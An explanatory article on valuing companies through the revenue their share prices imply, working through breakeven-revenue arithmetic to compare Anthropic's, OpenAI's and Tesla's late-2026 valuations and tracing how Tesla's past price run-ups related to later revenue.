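# AI company valuations and Tesla's: how share prices reflect revenue that has not yet arrived

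## How a share price implies future revenue

A company's share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn over the rest of its life, so a company with modest sales today can be very expensive if investors expect much larger sales later. In 2026, the best-known artificial intelligence companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are valued at around a trillion dollars or more on yearly revenue in the tens of billions. Both supporters of such valuations and critics who think them reckless often cite Tesla, the electric-car maker, whose market value was very high relative to its car sales for years.

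Both sides are making a claim about future revenue. Simple arithmetic can turn a share price into an estimate of that revenue, given assumptions about profit, growth and how long investors are willing to wait.

### What a share is a claim on

A share of common stock is part ownership of a company, with a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders receive money through dividends, through buybacks (the company buying its own shares), or by selling to someone who expects those payments later. None of this money is guaranteed. A company can stop its dividend, and if it fails, common shareholders have the last claim on its assets, as the University of Miami School of Law's *Common Stock* explains.

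Only shares with a claim on a company's money matter for its valuation, and some shares carry votes without any such claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that has 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no economic rights. A company owned by the co-founders will hold that share.

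Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares. A company with 2 billion shares at $50 has a market capitalisation of $100 billion. A fully diluted figure also counts the shares that options, convertible securities and staff awards would add. If those came to 200 million shares, the figure would be $110 billion. The difference matters for young technology companies, which pay staff partly in shares. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, points out that Anthropic's target of up to $1.4 trillion in its November 2026 filing was a fully diluted figure.

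Investors usually compare share prices using multiples. The price-to-sales multiple is market capitalisation divided by a year's revenue, and the price-to-earnings multiple is market capitalisation divided by a year's net profit. *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, reports that General Motors had revenue of $9.83 billion and net profit of $0.81 billion when its market capitalisation passed $10 billion. The company was therefore valued at about 1 times sales and 12 times earnings. A company that makes a loss has no meaningful price-to-earnings multiple, which is one reason discussions of AI companies focus on price-to-sales multiples.

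### Which revenue

Trailing revenue is what a company has booked over the last 12 months. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue or ARR, is the latest month or quarter scaled up to a full year. To calculate it, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

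A fast-growing company's run-rate is far higher than its trailing revenue. If revenue grows 10% a month, growth alone puts the run-rate 60% above trailing revenue. Anthropic has grown faster than that at times. It took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.73 billion in the first, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Four such quarters would make $46 billion, but the run-rate was above $65 billion. In 2025 Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion, while its published run-rate had passed $9 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion in 2026 and to end the year at a run-rate of $70 billion or more. 董静 relayed those figures from Bloomberg's reporting in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

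The choice of measure can therefore halve or double a price-to-sales multiple. Run-rate revenue is probably the better guide to next year if growth continues, but The Next Web's *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* warns that one strong month can inflate it. It is also unclear how much of that revenue will recur. ARR once stood for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions, but according to a February 2026 commentary in Fortune, AI companies now include one-off and usage-based contracts, which are much harder to predict.

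Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays as revenue and lists the provider's share as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales on Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO different balance sheets make comparison difficult*. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $30, other costs are $50 and the AI company makes $20. Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a margin of 20%, while OpenAI's gives revenue of $70 and a margin of almost 29%. The profit is $20 either way, but for the same company value, the price-to-sales multiple is more than 40% higher under OpenAI's method.

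### Why equal revenue can deserve unequal prices

Two more terms, net margin and the discount rate, explain most of the spread in multiples. Net margin is the share of revenue left as profit after all costs and taxes. Damodaran puts it at 53% for the chip designer Nvidia in late 2025 and at about 5% for even the best-run discount retailers. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require, which they use to convert future money into today's value. At a discount rate of 9%, $109 due in a year is worth $100 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth $42. Damodaran estimated that investors in November 2025 required about 8% on the average large American stock, 9% to 12% on riskier ones and 6% to 7% on safer ones.

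Two hypothetical companies, a grocer and a software maker, each have revenue of $10 billion and a discount rate of 9%. At that rate, $1 a year forever is worth $11.11, because $11.11 invested at 9% yields $1 a year.

The grocer has a 5% margin and no growth, and pays out its whole profit of $0.5 billion every year. It is worth $5.6 billion, or 0.56 times sales. If the software maker also doesn't grow but has a 25% margin, it pays out $2.5 billion a year and is worth $27.8 billion, or 2.8 times sales. If it instead pays nothing for five years while it expands, and from the sixth year has revenue of $50 billion and pays out $12.5 billion a year, it will be worth $139 billion at the end of the fifth year. That makes it worth $90 billion today, or 9 times current sales. This multiple is sixteen times the grocer's, but both prices are justified by the companies' future payouts.

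A high multiple is not by itself evidence of a bubble, but a gap between the multiples of similar companies needs an explanation. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced an annual revenue run-rate of $30 billion, having raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February. OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, with monthly revenue that implied $24 billion a year. Martin Peers took this as a sign that OpenAI was too expensive, in The Information's *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*. It could equally have meant that Anthropic's February valuation was too low, and the multiples alone were not enough to tell which.

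### Breakeven revenue

Damodaran takes a company's market capitalisation as given and solves for the revenue that would justify it, whereas an analyst would normally forecast revenue and work out a value from it. The result is breakeven revenue, which the company must eventually reach for today's buyer to earn the required return, given assumptions about margin, growth and waiting time. Damodaran uses revenue because accounting choices distort it less than they distort profit (the cloud example is a partial exception) and because anyone can compare it with the size of the company's market.

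The simplest version assumes a steady state, in which the company grows forever at a rate no higher than the economy's. Besides revenue, it uses the net margin, the discount rate *r*, the long-run growth rate *g*, and the return on equity, which is net profit as a percentage of the money shareholders have put into the business or left in it.

Next year's profit is this year's revenue × (1 + *g*) × net margin. Shareholders cannot have all of it, because growth costs money. If the company keeps back a fraction of its profit and earns its usual return on equity on that money, profit grows by the fraction times the return on equity. To grow at *g* it must therefore keep back *g* ÷ return on equity, and what it can pay out next year is:

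revenue × (1 + *g*) × net margin × (1 − *g* ÷ return on equity)

A shareholder's yearly return has two parts, the cash received and the rise in the value of the shares. In steady state the value rises at *g*, like everything else about the company. For the total to equal *r*, the cash must come to *r* − *g* of the market capitalisation. Setting the two expressions for next year's cash equal and solving for revenue gives:

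**breakeven revenue = market capitalisation × (*r* − *g*) ÷ [(1 + *g*) × net margin × (1 − *g* ÷ return on equity)]**

Damodaran's main example is Nvidia, which reached a market capitalisation of $5 trillion in autumn 2025. The slides for the same analysis, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, set *r* at 9%, one percentage point above the rate for the average American company, because Nvidia is riskier. Long-run growth is 4%, roughly the growth rate of the economy including inflation. The net margin is 53.01% and the return on equity is 64.44%, both Nvidia's recent figures.

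The top of the formula is the cash shareholders need next year, $5 trillion × 5%, or $250 billion. The bottom is 1.04 × 0.5301 × 0.938, or about 0.517, so each dollar of revenue this year supports about 52 cents of cash for shareholders next year. Dividing the top by the bottom gives a required revenue of about $483 billion this year.

### The cost of waiting

That figure would be enough only if Nvidia already had the revenue. Buyers who have to wait for it need a return in the meantime. Damodaran assumes a wait of five years, during which shareholders receive cash worth 2% of the market capitalisation each year. They require 9% a year, so the other 7% has to come from growth in the company's value, which must rise from $5 trillion to $5 trillion × 1.07⁵, or about $7 trillion, after five years. The revenue needed to support that value rises by the same factor, 1.40, to about $678 billion.

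The factor compounds, so a longer wait raises the revenue needed to justify a given price. Damodaran's August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, apply similar reasoning to Anthropic at $2 trillion, the price then rumoured for its first public share sale. With a 10% discount rate and an after-tax operating margin of 30%, Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matured in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen.

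The other inputs matter at least as much. The table shows what Nvidia's $5 trillion valuation requires when one or two of them change and the rest stay the same as in Damodaran's example.

| Assumptions | Breakeven revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Damodaran's inputs, no wait | $483 billion |
| Five-year wait, 2% cash yield | $678 billion |
| Ten-year wait, 2% cash yield | $951 billion |
| Discount rate of 10%, no wait | $580 billion |
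| Net margin halved to 26.5%, no wait | $967 billion |
| Net margin of 5% and return on equity of 10%, no wait | $8 trillion |

Damodaran's 9% discount rate went with a yield of about 4% on ten-year US government bonds. *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that the yield had reached 5.29% by the end of September 2026. Adding the whole increase to *r* raises Nvidia's no-wait figure to about $608 billion. If the higher yield simply reflects higher expected inflation, though, *g* should rise as well, and the figure barely changes, to $488 billion, because it depends mostly on the gap between *r* and *g*.

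Damodaran judges the revenue a share price implies by asking first whether it is possible given the size of the market, then whether it is plausible given how such businesses work, and finally whether it is probable. When Nvidia's market capitalisation slipped to $4.3 trillion, the company needed revenue of about $590 billion by 2030 to justify that value, or growth of about 26% a year. Damodaran thought this was possible and plausible but doubted that it was probable, because competition was likely to reduce both growth and margins.

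### What the calculation leaves open

The formula has several unknowns, so no one can infer investors' beliefs precisely from a price alone. Buyers at $5 trillion may expect $678 billion of revenue at a 53% margin, about twice that revenue at half the margin, or less revenue sooner. They may also accept a lower return. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) set Anthropic's price at $2 trillion and solved for the buyer's return. It assumed that after next year revenue would grow at the fastest ten-year rate achieved by Alphabet, Google's parent company. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over the decade, less than a government bond pays. If it is about $193 billion, the return is 11.4% to 13.9% a year. In the newsletter's view, six quarters of history were too few to tell which outcome to expect.

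Phalippou objects to valuing such companies from forecasts at all, because the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and nobody knows the inputs for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. This seems right as a criticism of people who announce that Anthropic is worth a particular sum. It applies less to breakeven revenue, which is what a buyer has to believe sales will reach rather than a forecast of them. But it still applies partly, since calculating breakeven revenue requires guessing the future margin, the return on equity and the length of the wait.

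A share price reflects an average of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and this average can be very different from the most likely outcome. For example, a company might have a 60% chance of reaching $100 billion of revenue in ten years, a 30% chance of $500 billion and a 10% chance of $3 trillion. The average is $510 billion, but there is a 90% chance that revenue will be lower. An investor who paid a price based on that average would probably be disappointed, even though the price was fair. To judge whether buyers had been too hopeful, one would have to look at the results of many such companies.

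The average can also lie below the most likely outcome. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, valued Anthropic on what he saw as its most likely path, with revenue approaching $1 trillion by 2036. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) that his best case was $1.5 trillion and his worst $200 billion. If the best and worst cases each had a one-in-four probability (an invented weighting), average revenue would be $925 billion, because the worst case is further from the central figure than the best case is.

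The average across possible outcomes depends heavily on how large the best ones could be, and some investors imagine very large ones for AI. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is* (The Blind Squirrel, 2026), an anonymous newsletter, reports a joke among venture capitalists that the average of zero and infinity is infinity. It replaces infinity with a deliberately extravagant valuation of $120 trillion, about a year of world output. A 1% chance of that outcome still adds $1.2 trillion to the average before discounting. No one can tell a 1% chance of that outcome from a 0.3% chance, but the difference changes the average by more than $800 billion.

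A company that dominates its market will probably keep more of each dollar of revenue as profit than one with a small share. If so, the futures with the most revenue contribute even more to the share price than they would on revenue alone, and the average revenue behind the price is somewhat lower than a breakeven calculation with a single middling margin would give.

### Three tests of whether a price was realised

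People who say that a company "grew into" its valuation can mean at least three things. They can mean that the company reached the breakeven revenue its old price required, in the time assumed. They can mean that its market value is at least as high as it was when the shares traded at the old price. Or they can mean that someone who bought at the old price did at least as well as they would have with a fund that holds the whole stock market.

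A company can pass any of these tests and fail another. Suppose four companies each start with 1 billion shares at $100, a market capitalisation of $100 billion. Each needs $40 billion of revenue in ten years to break even, and none pays a dividend. The stock market returns 8% a year over the decade, which turns $100 into $216.

| Company | Revenue in year ten | Market capitalisation | Shares | Share price | Revenue arrived? | Value held? | Market's return earned? |
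| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | $45 billion | $70 billion | 1 billion | $70 | Yes | No | No |
| Birch | $45 billion | $240 billion | 1.5 billion | $160 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | $20 billion | $230 billion | 1 billion | $230 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hazel | $45 billion | $90 billion | 0.4 billion | $225 | Yes | No | Yes |

Alder made all the sales its investors hoped for, but a price war halved its margin. Birch more than doubled in value, but it issued 500 million new shares to pay for its expansion, which reduced the original owners' stake. Hazel spent its profits buying back its own shares, so the company is worth less in total but each remaining share is worth much more.

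Cedar missed its revenue target by half, but its shareholders still did better than the market. This can happen when investors come to expect that a new product will bring in the money later. Shareholders who bought at $100 got their return from investors who bought at $230. The breakeven revenue at the new price is higher and further in the future.

The market-value test is the weakest of the three because an owner who gets the same $100 back after ten years without a dividend has still lost money to inflation. The results of all three tests also depend on when someone applies them. Damodaran looked at companies that had set records for market capitalisation and found that investors who bought Microsoft in 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom, did badly at first but well if they held on long enough. For General Electric, holding on longer made the result worse.

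## How AI companies and Tesla are priced at the end of 2026

Anthropic and Tesla had nearly the same market capitalisation in late 2026, about $1.5 trillion each. Tesla had more revenue, but its revenue had not grown in a year, while Anthropic's was 12 times as large as a year earlier. The table compares both with OpenAI, which has no public share price. The $1.25 trillion shown for OpenAI is the valuation it was seeking from private investors, a target it had already lowered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

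The multiples use third-quarter revenue and profit times four so that the three companies can be compared. Anthropic's results are from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and Tesla's are from Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). Tesla's market capitalisation is its closing price on 21 October (凤凰网, *特斯拉第三季度净利润7.87亿美元 同比大降43%*, 2026) times the 3.95 billion shares listed in its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

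| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of price | 1 December | Latest target, reported 4 December | 21 October |
| Share price | $110 | None | $386.47 |
| Market capitalisation | $1.47 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.53 trillion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $28.05 billion |
| Growth | 12-fold in a year | About 50% in a quarter | −0.2% in a year |
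| Third-quarter operating result | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of about $13.6 billion | Profit of $0.72 billion |
| Third-quarter net result | Loss of $23.3 billion | Not public | Profit of $0.79 billion |
| Price-to-sales multiple | 22 | 31 | 14 |
| Price-to-earnings multiple | None | None | 485 |

OpenAI's loss is an estimate based on EconoTimes' statement that it was 24 times Anthropic's, and the two companies' accounting differs. Tesla's shares traded between $297 and $499 over the 52 weeks to October, which at the present share count values the company at between $1.2 trillion and $2 trillion.

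### Anthropic's listing

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It later sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The first trade was at $111.50. By the close the price had fallen to $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The sale was the largest ever, though its reported size depends on which shares are counted. The banks running it used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, so Anthropic (2026) gave a combined total of $119.5 billion when the sale closed. SpaceX set the previous record in June, at $75 billion or $86.2 billion. The higher figure,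 from *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), probably includes the banks' option too.

The shares fell to about $82 in the following week, slightly below the offer price, but were above $110 by 1 December. EconoTimes links the rise to the period when stock indexes added Anthropic, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The public offering covered only about one in twelve of Anthropic's shares, so fairly little buying could have moved the price a lot.

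### Why the first close was worth both $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion

Reports of Anthropic's first day of public trading gave the same closing share price but different valuations. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the company's value at $1.3 trillion, while ABC News put it at $1.75 trillion. The share counts in the prospectus explain most of the difference.

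Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) quotes the share counts from the 10 November version of the filing. Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale. It then sold 302 million more than that version assumed, bringing the total to about 13.39 billion. At $97.17 each, those shares were worth $1.30 trillion.

The $1.75 trillion figure requires about 18 billion shares. The prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares that staff and others could buy through options and 1.07 billion promised to staff as awards. Adding these brings the count to 16.24 billion and the value to $1.58 trillion, but about 1.8 billion shares remain unexplained. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, mentions "other securities" that could become shares, and these may make up the rest. The press seems to have used the same count throughout,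 since the $2.01 trillion reported at the opening price also implies 18 billion shares.

So the lower figure is a basic count and the higher is fully diluted. The fully diluted count is the better guide to a buyer's share of future profits, because staff will probably take up most of their options and awards. Multiplying the share price by this count overstates the company's value a little, since people who exercise options pay for their shares. Tesla's 3.95 billion shares are a basic count, so the table above uses the basic count for Anthropic as well. At $110 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted value is about $1.98 trillion.

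### Revenue growth and the multiple

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*. Damodaran put that at about fourteen times its revenue in the first half of 2025. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

Anthropic's quarterly increase fell in dollars, from $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, as well as in percentage terms, where a decline is usual as a company gets larger. Nolan reported that price cuts and contractual discounts took away about $600 million, less than half of that drop. Damodaran also cites OpenAI's gain in market share, Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity and some businesses' move to cheaper open-source models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic's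 models had been weak for a time compared with its rivals' and that growth was likely to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, the slowdown was temporary, but it could last if customers have found cheaper models that are good enough.

Revenue is changing so fast that the price-to-sales multiple depends heavily on the period chosen. Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to the end of September 2026 was about $35 billion, made up of $33.3 billion from the first three quarters of 2026 and roughly $2 billion from the last quarter of 2025. The $2 billion is 2025's total of $4.6 billion minus revenue from that year's first three quarters, and it fits the run-rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

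| Anthropic's revenue measure | Revenue | Multiple at $1.47 trillion (basic) | Multiple at $1.98 trillion (fully diluted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 320 | 430 |
| Trailing revenue to September 2026 | $35 billion | 42 | 56 |
| Third quarter of 2026 times four | $68 billion | 22 | 29 |

Anthropic trades at either 56 or 22 times sales, depending on which period's revenue is used, so an accurate multiple can make it look expensive or cheap. The choice of period should matter much less for Tesla, because its revenue is barely changing.

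Profit is harder to compare. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing capacity bought at short notice. Leaving out share-based pay and charitable donations, it made $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue. Its net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly from notes that holders can convert into Anthropic shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss. The same rule caused most of an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year, when the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, according to Mowshowitz.

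### The revenue these prices require

Damodaran estimated in August that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue after ten years to justify a price of $2 trillion. This breakeven revenue rises in proportion to market capitalisation, so it is almost the same at the fully diluted value of $1.98 trillion and about $880 billion at the basic value of $1.47 trillion.

In late 2025, Damodaran also calculated that, at a net margin of 5.31%, Tesla would need more than $2.2 trillion in revenue to justify its share price. That is about twenty times its present revenue. At its net margin of 2.8% in the third quarter of 2026, Tesla would need roughly twice as much. Shareholders probably expect Tesla to become a different business with much higher margins, rather than to sell $2 trillion of anything at a carmaker's margin.

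The late-2025 analysis assumed a shorter wait than the August one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The next table applies the August assumptions to all three companies and varies Tesla's margin. The last two columns compare the required revenue with four times third-quarter revenue.

| Company | Market capitalisation | Margin | Revenue needed in ten years | Multiple of present revenue | Growth per year |
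| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, basic | $1.47 trillion | 30% | $0.88 trillion | 13 | 29% |
| Anthropic, fully diluted | $1.98 trillion | 30% | $1.19 trillion | 17 | 33% |
| OpenAI, at its target | $1.25 trillion | 30% | $0.75 trillion | 19 | 34% |
| Tesla | $1.53 trillion | 30% | $0.92 trillion | 8 | 23% |
| Tesla | $1.53 trillion | 10% | $2.75 trillion | 25 | 38% |
| Tesla | $1.53 trillion | 5.31% | $5.2 trillion | 46 | 47% |

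The low-margin rows probably make Tesla look better than it should, because they assume it would need to reinvest no larger a share of its profit than an AI company would. The 30% rows depend on a margin that none of the three companies comes close to earning today.

At equal margins, Anthropic and Tesla need almost the same revenue in ten years. Tesla starts with more, but its revenue is slightly lower than it was a year ago, while Anthropic's is growing. To reach $880 billion a year, Anthropic would have to increase its quarterly revenue by $5.1 billion every quarter for ten years. In the third quarter, a disappointing one, it added $5.4 billion. On the fully diluted share count, it would have to add $7 billion every quarter, slightly more than in its best quarter so far. Tesla would have to add $5 billion every quarter even at a 30% margin.

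PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, looked at a shorter period and calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the price, it is now about $710 billion to $920 billion on the fully diluted count, so revenue would have to grow at least tenfold in about four years. This growth is much steeper than the path in the table, mainly because it has to happen sooner.

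Anthropic's cash and spending commitments make its figures less exact than they look. The company had $114 billion in cash before the listing, by Damodaran's count, and the share sales brought in almost $118 billion more before fees. A buyer therefore pays partly for cash, and subtracting it would lower the basic requirement by about a sixth, to roughly $740 billion. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so it may not hold the cash for long.

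The other is that the price moves so much. When the shares rose from $82 to $110 in a week, the annual revenue needed in ten years rose by about $225 billion. Anthropic published no quarterly results that week. Some investors may have become more hopeful, but their expectations of sales in 2036 seem unlikely to have changed by that much in seven days.

### Continued growth and products not yet sold at scale

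Both prices depend mostly on future growth. Suppose investors paid 25 times yearly profit for each company's present business and nothing for growth beyond that. Tesla's third-quarter profit, times four, would then be worth $79 billion, or 5% of its market capitalisation. This somewhat understates the value of Tesla's present business, because heavy spending on AI and robots has reduced its profit. Adding back the whole increase in its operating expenses over the past year, and ignoring tax, raises the figure to 14%. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit would be worth $250 billion, or 17% of its basic market capitalisation.

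Each price depends on a different kind of future. Anthropic's depends on growing sales of a product it already sells. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, over twelve times as many as a year before. EconoTimes also reports a net revenue retention of 900%, meaning that existing customers spent nine times as much as in the previous year. If that figure covers the same period as the twelvefold growth in revenue, about three-quarters of Anthropic's present revenue comes from customers it already had a year ago.

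Cars still made up 73% of Tesla's revenue in the third quarter, and deliveries fell 2% over the year. Much of the company's market capitalisation depends on two newer products, driverless taxis and a humanoid robot called Optimus. Tesla began giving rides in its purpose-built Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. Tesla's taxis had driven a total of nearly 2 million miles without supervision, according to *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%* (李, 2026). The first production robots had only just left the factory.

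At an assumed fare of $3 a mile, 2 million miles would have earned $6 million, slightly less than Tesla's total revenue in an average half hour.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, is further along. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier. If each subscriber paid $100 a month (also an assumed price), subscriptions would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, or just under 2% of Tesla's revenue.

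Anthropic's quarterly revenue shows shareholders fairly directly whether the company is still growing as fast as its price requires. Tesla's revenue is almost no guide to its driverless taxis or robots, so its shareholders have to judge those from miles driven, permits and demonstrations. A good or bad quarter for car sales need not change their view much.

Part of Anthropic's price also depends on products that don't exist yet, though, so the contrast is one of degree. Its customers can't go on multiplying their spending by nine every year, and revenue near $1 trillion would probably require AI that does many kinds of work it can't do today. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

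### Where OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia fall

OpenAI's valuation, like Anthropic's, depends on its existing business continuing to grow. In the spring OpenAI was valued at about 36 times its run-rate revenue and Anthropic at 13 times. That gap has almost closed, with OpenAI's target valuation now at 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and Anthropic's fully diluted valuation at 29 times. Most of the change came from Anthropic's valuation, which rose about fivefold. But OpenAI's growth has recently stalled. EconoTimes reports that its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The company had expected to end the year at $70 billion or more.

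SpaceX launches rockets, sells satellite internet access and owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. Its market capitalisation was about $1.95 trillion on 19 November, down from $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading in June. Under the table's assumptions, it would need yearly revenue of about $1.17 trillion in ten years. Some of its AI income depends on Anthropic, which has agreed to buy more than $100 billion of computing from it, according to Deutscher.

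Nvidia needs the least growth of the group. Its market capitalisation had fallen from $5 trillion in autumn 2025 to $3.6 trillion, which lowers Damodaran's breakeven revenue after a five-year wait from $678 billion to about $490 billion. His growth figures imply that Nvidia's revenue was already about $186 billion a year in late 2025, so it needed to reach about 2.6 times that level while keeping its 53% margin. Its chips are used on a very large scale, but many buyers are AI companies or the cloud providers that serve them. If Anthropic and OpenAI miss the revenue their valuations require, Nvidia's sales will probably suffer too.

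## What Tesla's price required and what arrived

Tesla's shares have looked expensive by ordinary standards for most of the time since the company listed in June 2010. Shares bought in March 2014, when critics already thought the price far too high, were worth 25 times as much by December 2026. Those bought at the peak in November 2021 had lost 10% of their value, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by more than half.

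The table shows Tesla's market capitalisation at the end of each year and the revenue and deliveries from its annual reports. The last row uses the closing price on 7 December and third-quarter results multiplied by four.

| Year | Revenue | Cars delivered | Market capitalisation | Price-to-sales multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | $0.12 billion | A few hundred | $2.5 billion | 21 |
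| 2013 | $2.0 billion | 22,000 | $18.5 billion | 9 |
| 2016 | $7.0 billion | 76,000 | $34 billion | 5 |
| 2019 | $24.6 billion | 367,000 | $76 billion | 3 |
| 2020 | $31.5 billion | 500,000 | $670 billion | 21 |
| 2021 | $53.8 billion | 936,000 | $1.06 trillion | 20 |
| 2022 | $81.5 billion | 1.31 million | $390 billion | 5 |
| 2023 | $96.8 billion | 1.81 million | $790 billion | 8 |
| 2024 | $97.7 billion | 1.79 million | $1.3 trillion | 13 |
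| 2025 | $94.8 billion | 1.64 million | $1.5 trillion | 16 |
| 2026 | $112 billion | 1.95 million | $1.45 trillion | 13 |

The last row may make 2026 look too strong, because the third quarter can be unusually good. Tesla set a delivery record in the third quarter of 2025, when Americans hurried to buy before a federal tax credit expired, according to Axios' *Tesla posts record revenue but profit falls short* (2025).

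Until 2019 the multiple fell as revenue grew, as is usual for a growing company. In 2020 market capitalisation rose almost ninefold while revenue rose 28%. Shareholders' later returns depended mostly on whether they bought before or after that year.

Tesla split each share into five in 2020 and each of those into three in 2022, so one share from before August 2020 is now fifteen. The prices below are adjusted for both splits, with the original price in brackets where it helps. The closing price on 7 December 2026 was $368.12, according to *A 65-Year-Old Who Bought 1,000 Tesla Shares* (Moadel, 2026). Tesla has never paid a dividend, but the S&P 500 returns include a rough allowance for dividends.

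### The 2013 rise

Between 22 March 2013 and 26 February 2014, Tesla's share price rose from $36.62 to $253 ($2.44 to $16.87 after adjusting for later stock splits). In *Tesla: Anatomy of a Run-Up*, Damodaran and Cornell asked whether news about the business could explain this. Tesla suited the question because carmaking is a mature industry that grows slowly, so investors who valued Tesla at seven times as much must have expected it to take profits from other carmakers. Yet an index of those carmakers rose 16%, close to the S&P 500's 20% return.

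The two professors then valued Tesla on assumptions they considered aggressive. According to Cornell's follow-up, *The Tesla Run-Up*, these included a sustained period of 70% revenue growth. The valuation still came to only about $100 a share in the dollars of the time, or 40% of the market price. They concluded that the explanation was at least partly investor sentiment, meaning beliefs about future cash that the facts did not justify.

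Damodaran valued Tesla at $67.12 a share in September 2013, when the price was $170.62, according to Business Insider's *The Valuation Expert Who Nailed Apple Says That Tesla Is Worth A*. He assumed that in ten years Tesla would have Audi's revenue, about $65 billion, and Porsche's operating margin, about 12.5% before tax. By March 2014 the price was $220 ($14.67 adjusted for later stock splits). In *Return to the firing line*, Damodaran (2014) calculated that to justify that price at a 12% operating margin, Tesla would need more than $150 billion of yearly revenue in ten years. He forecast $79 billion.

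In *Tesla in November 2023*, Damodaran (2023) found that Tesla's revenue in the twelve months to September 2023 was $95.9 billion, well above his first forecast, with an operating margin of 11.2%. Revenue in 2024 was $97.7 billion, about two-thirds of what the March 2014 share price had required, even though Tesla had grown by 47% a year for a decade.

The $150 billion figure was probably too high, though. In later slides, *Tesla at a Trillion*, Damodaran noted that Tesla had spent far less on factories than he had expected. A company that needs less capital can pay out more of each dollar it earns, so it needs less revenue to justify the same price. It is hard to tell whether this correction lowers the required revenue to $98 billion.

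Buyers at $14.67 had 25 times their money by December 2026, against almost five times for the S&P 500. But in June 2019, more than five years after they bought, the shares had lost their early gains and traded at $12 ($180), below the purchase price, even though yearly revenue had grown about twelvefold.

### The 2020 rise

Damodaran first bought Tesla shares at that low point, when he put the chance that the company would fail at 20%. He sold in January 2020 at $640 a share ($42.67 adjusted for later stock splits). In *An Ode to Luck*, Damodaran (2020) explained that even a more generous valuation gave only $427 a share, assuming revenue of $125 billion in 2030 and an operating margin of 12%. Revenue of $200 billion at an 18% margin would have supported $1,168, but he thought this stretched what was possible.

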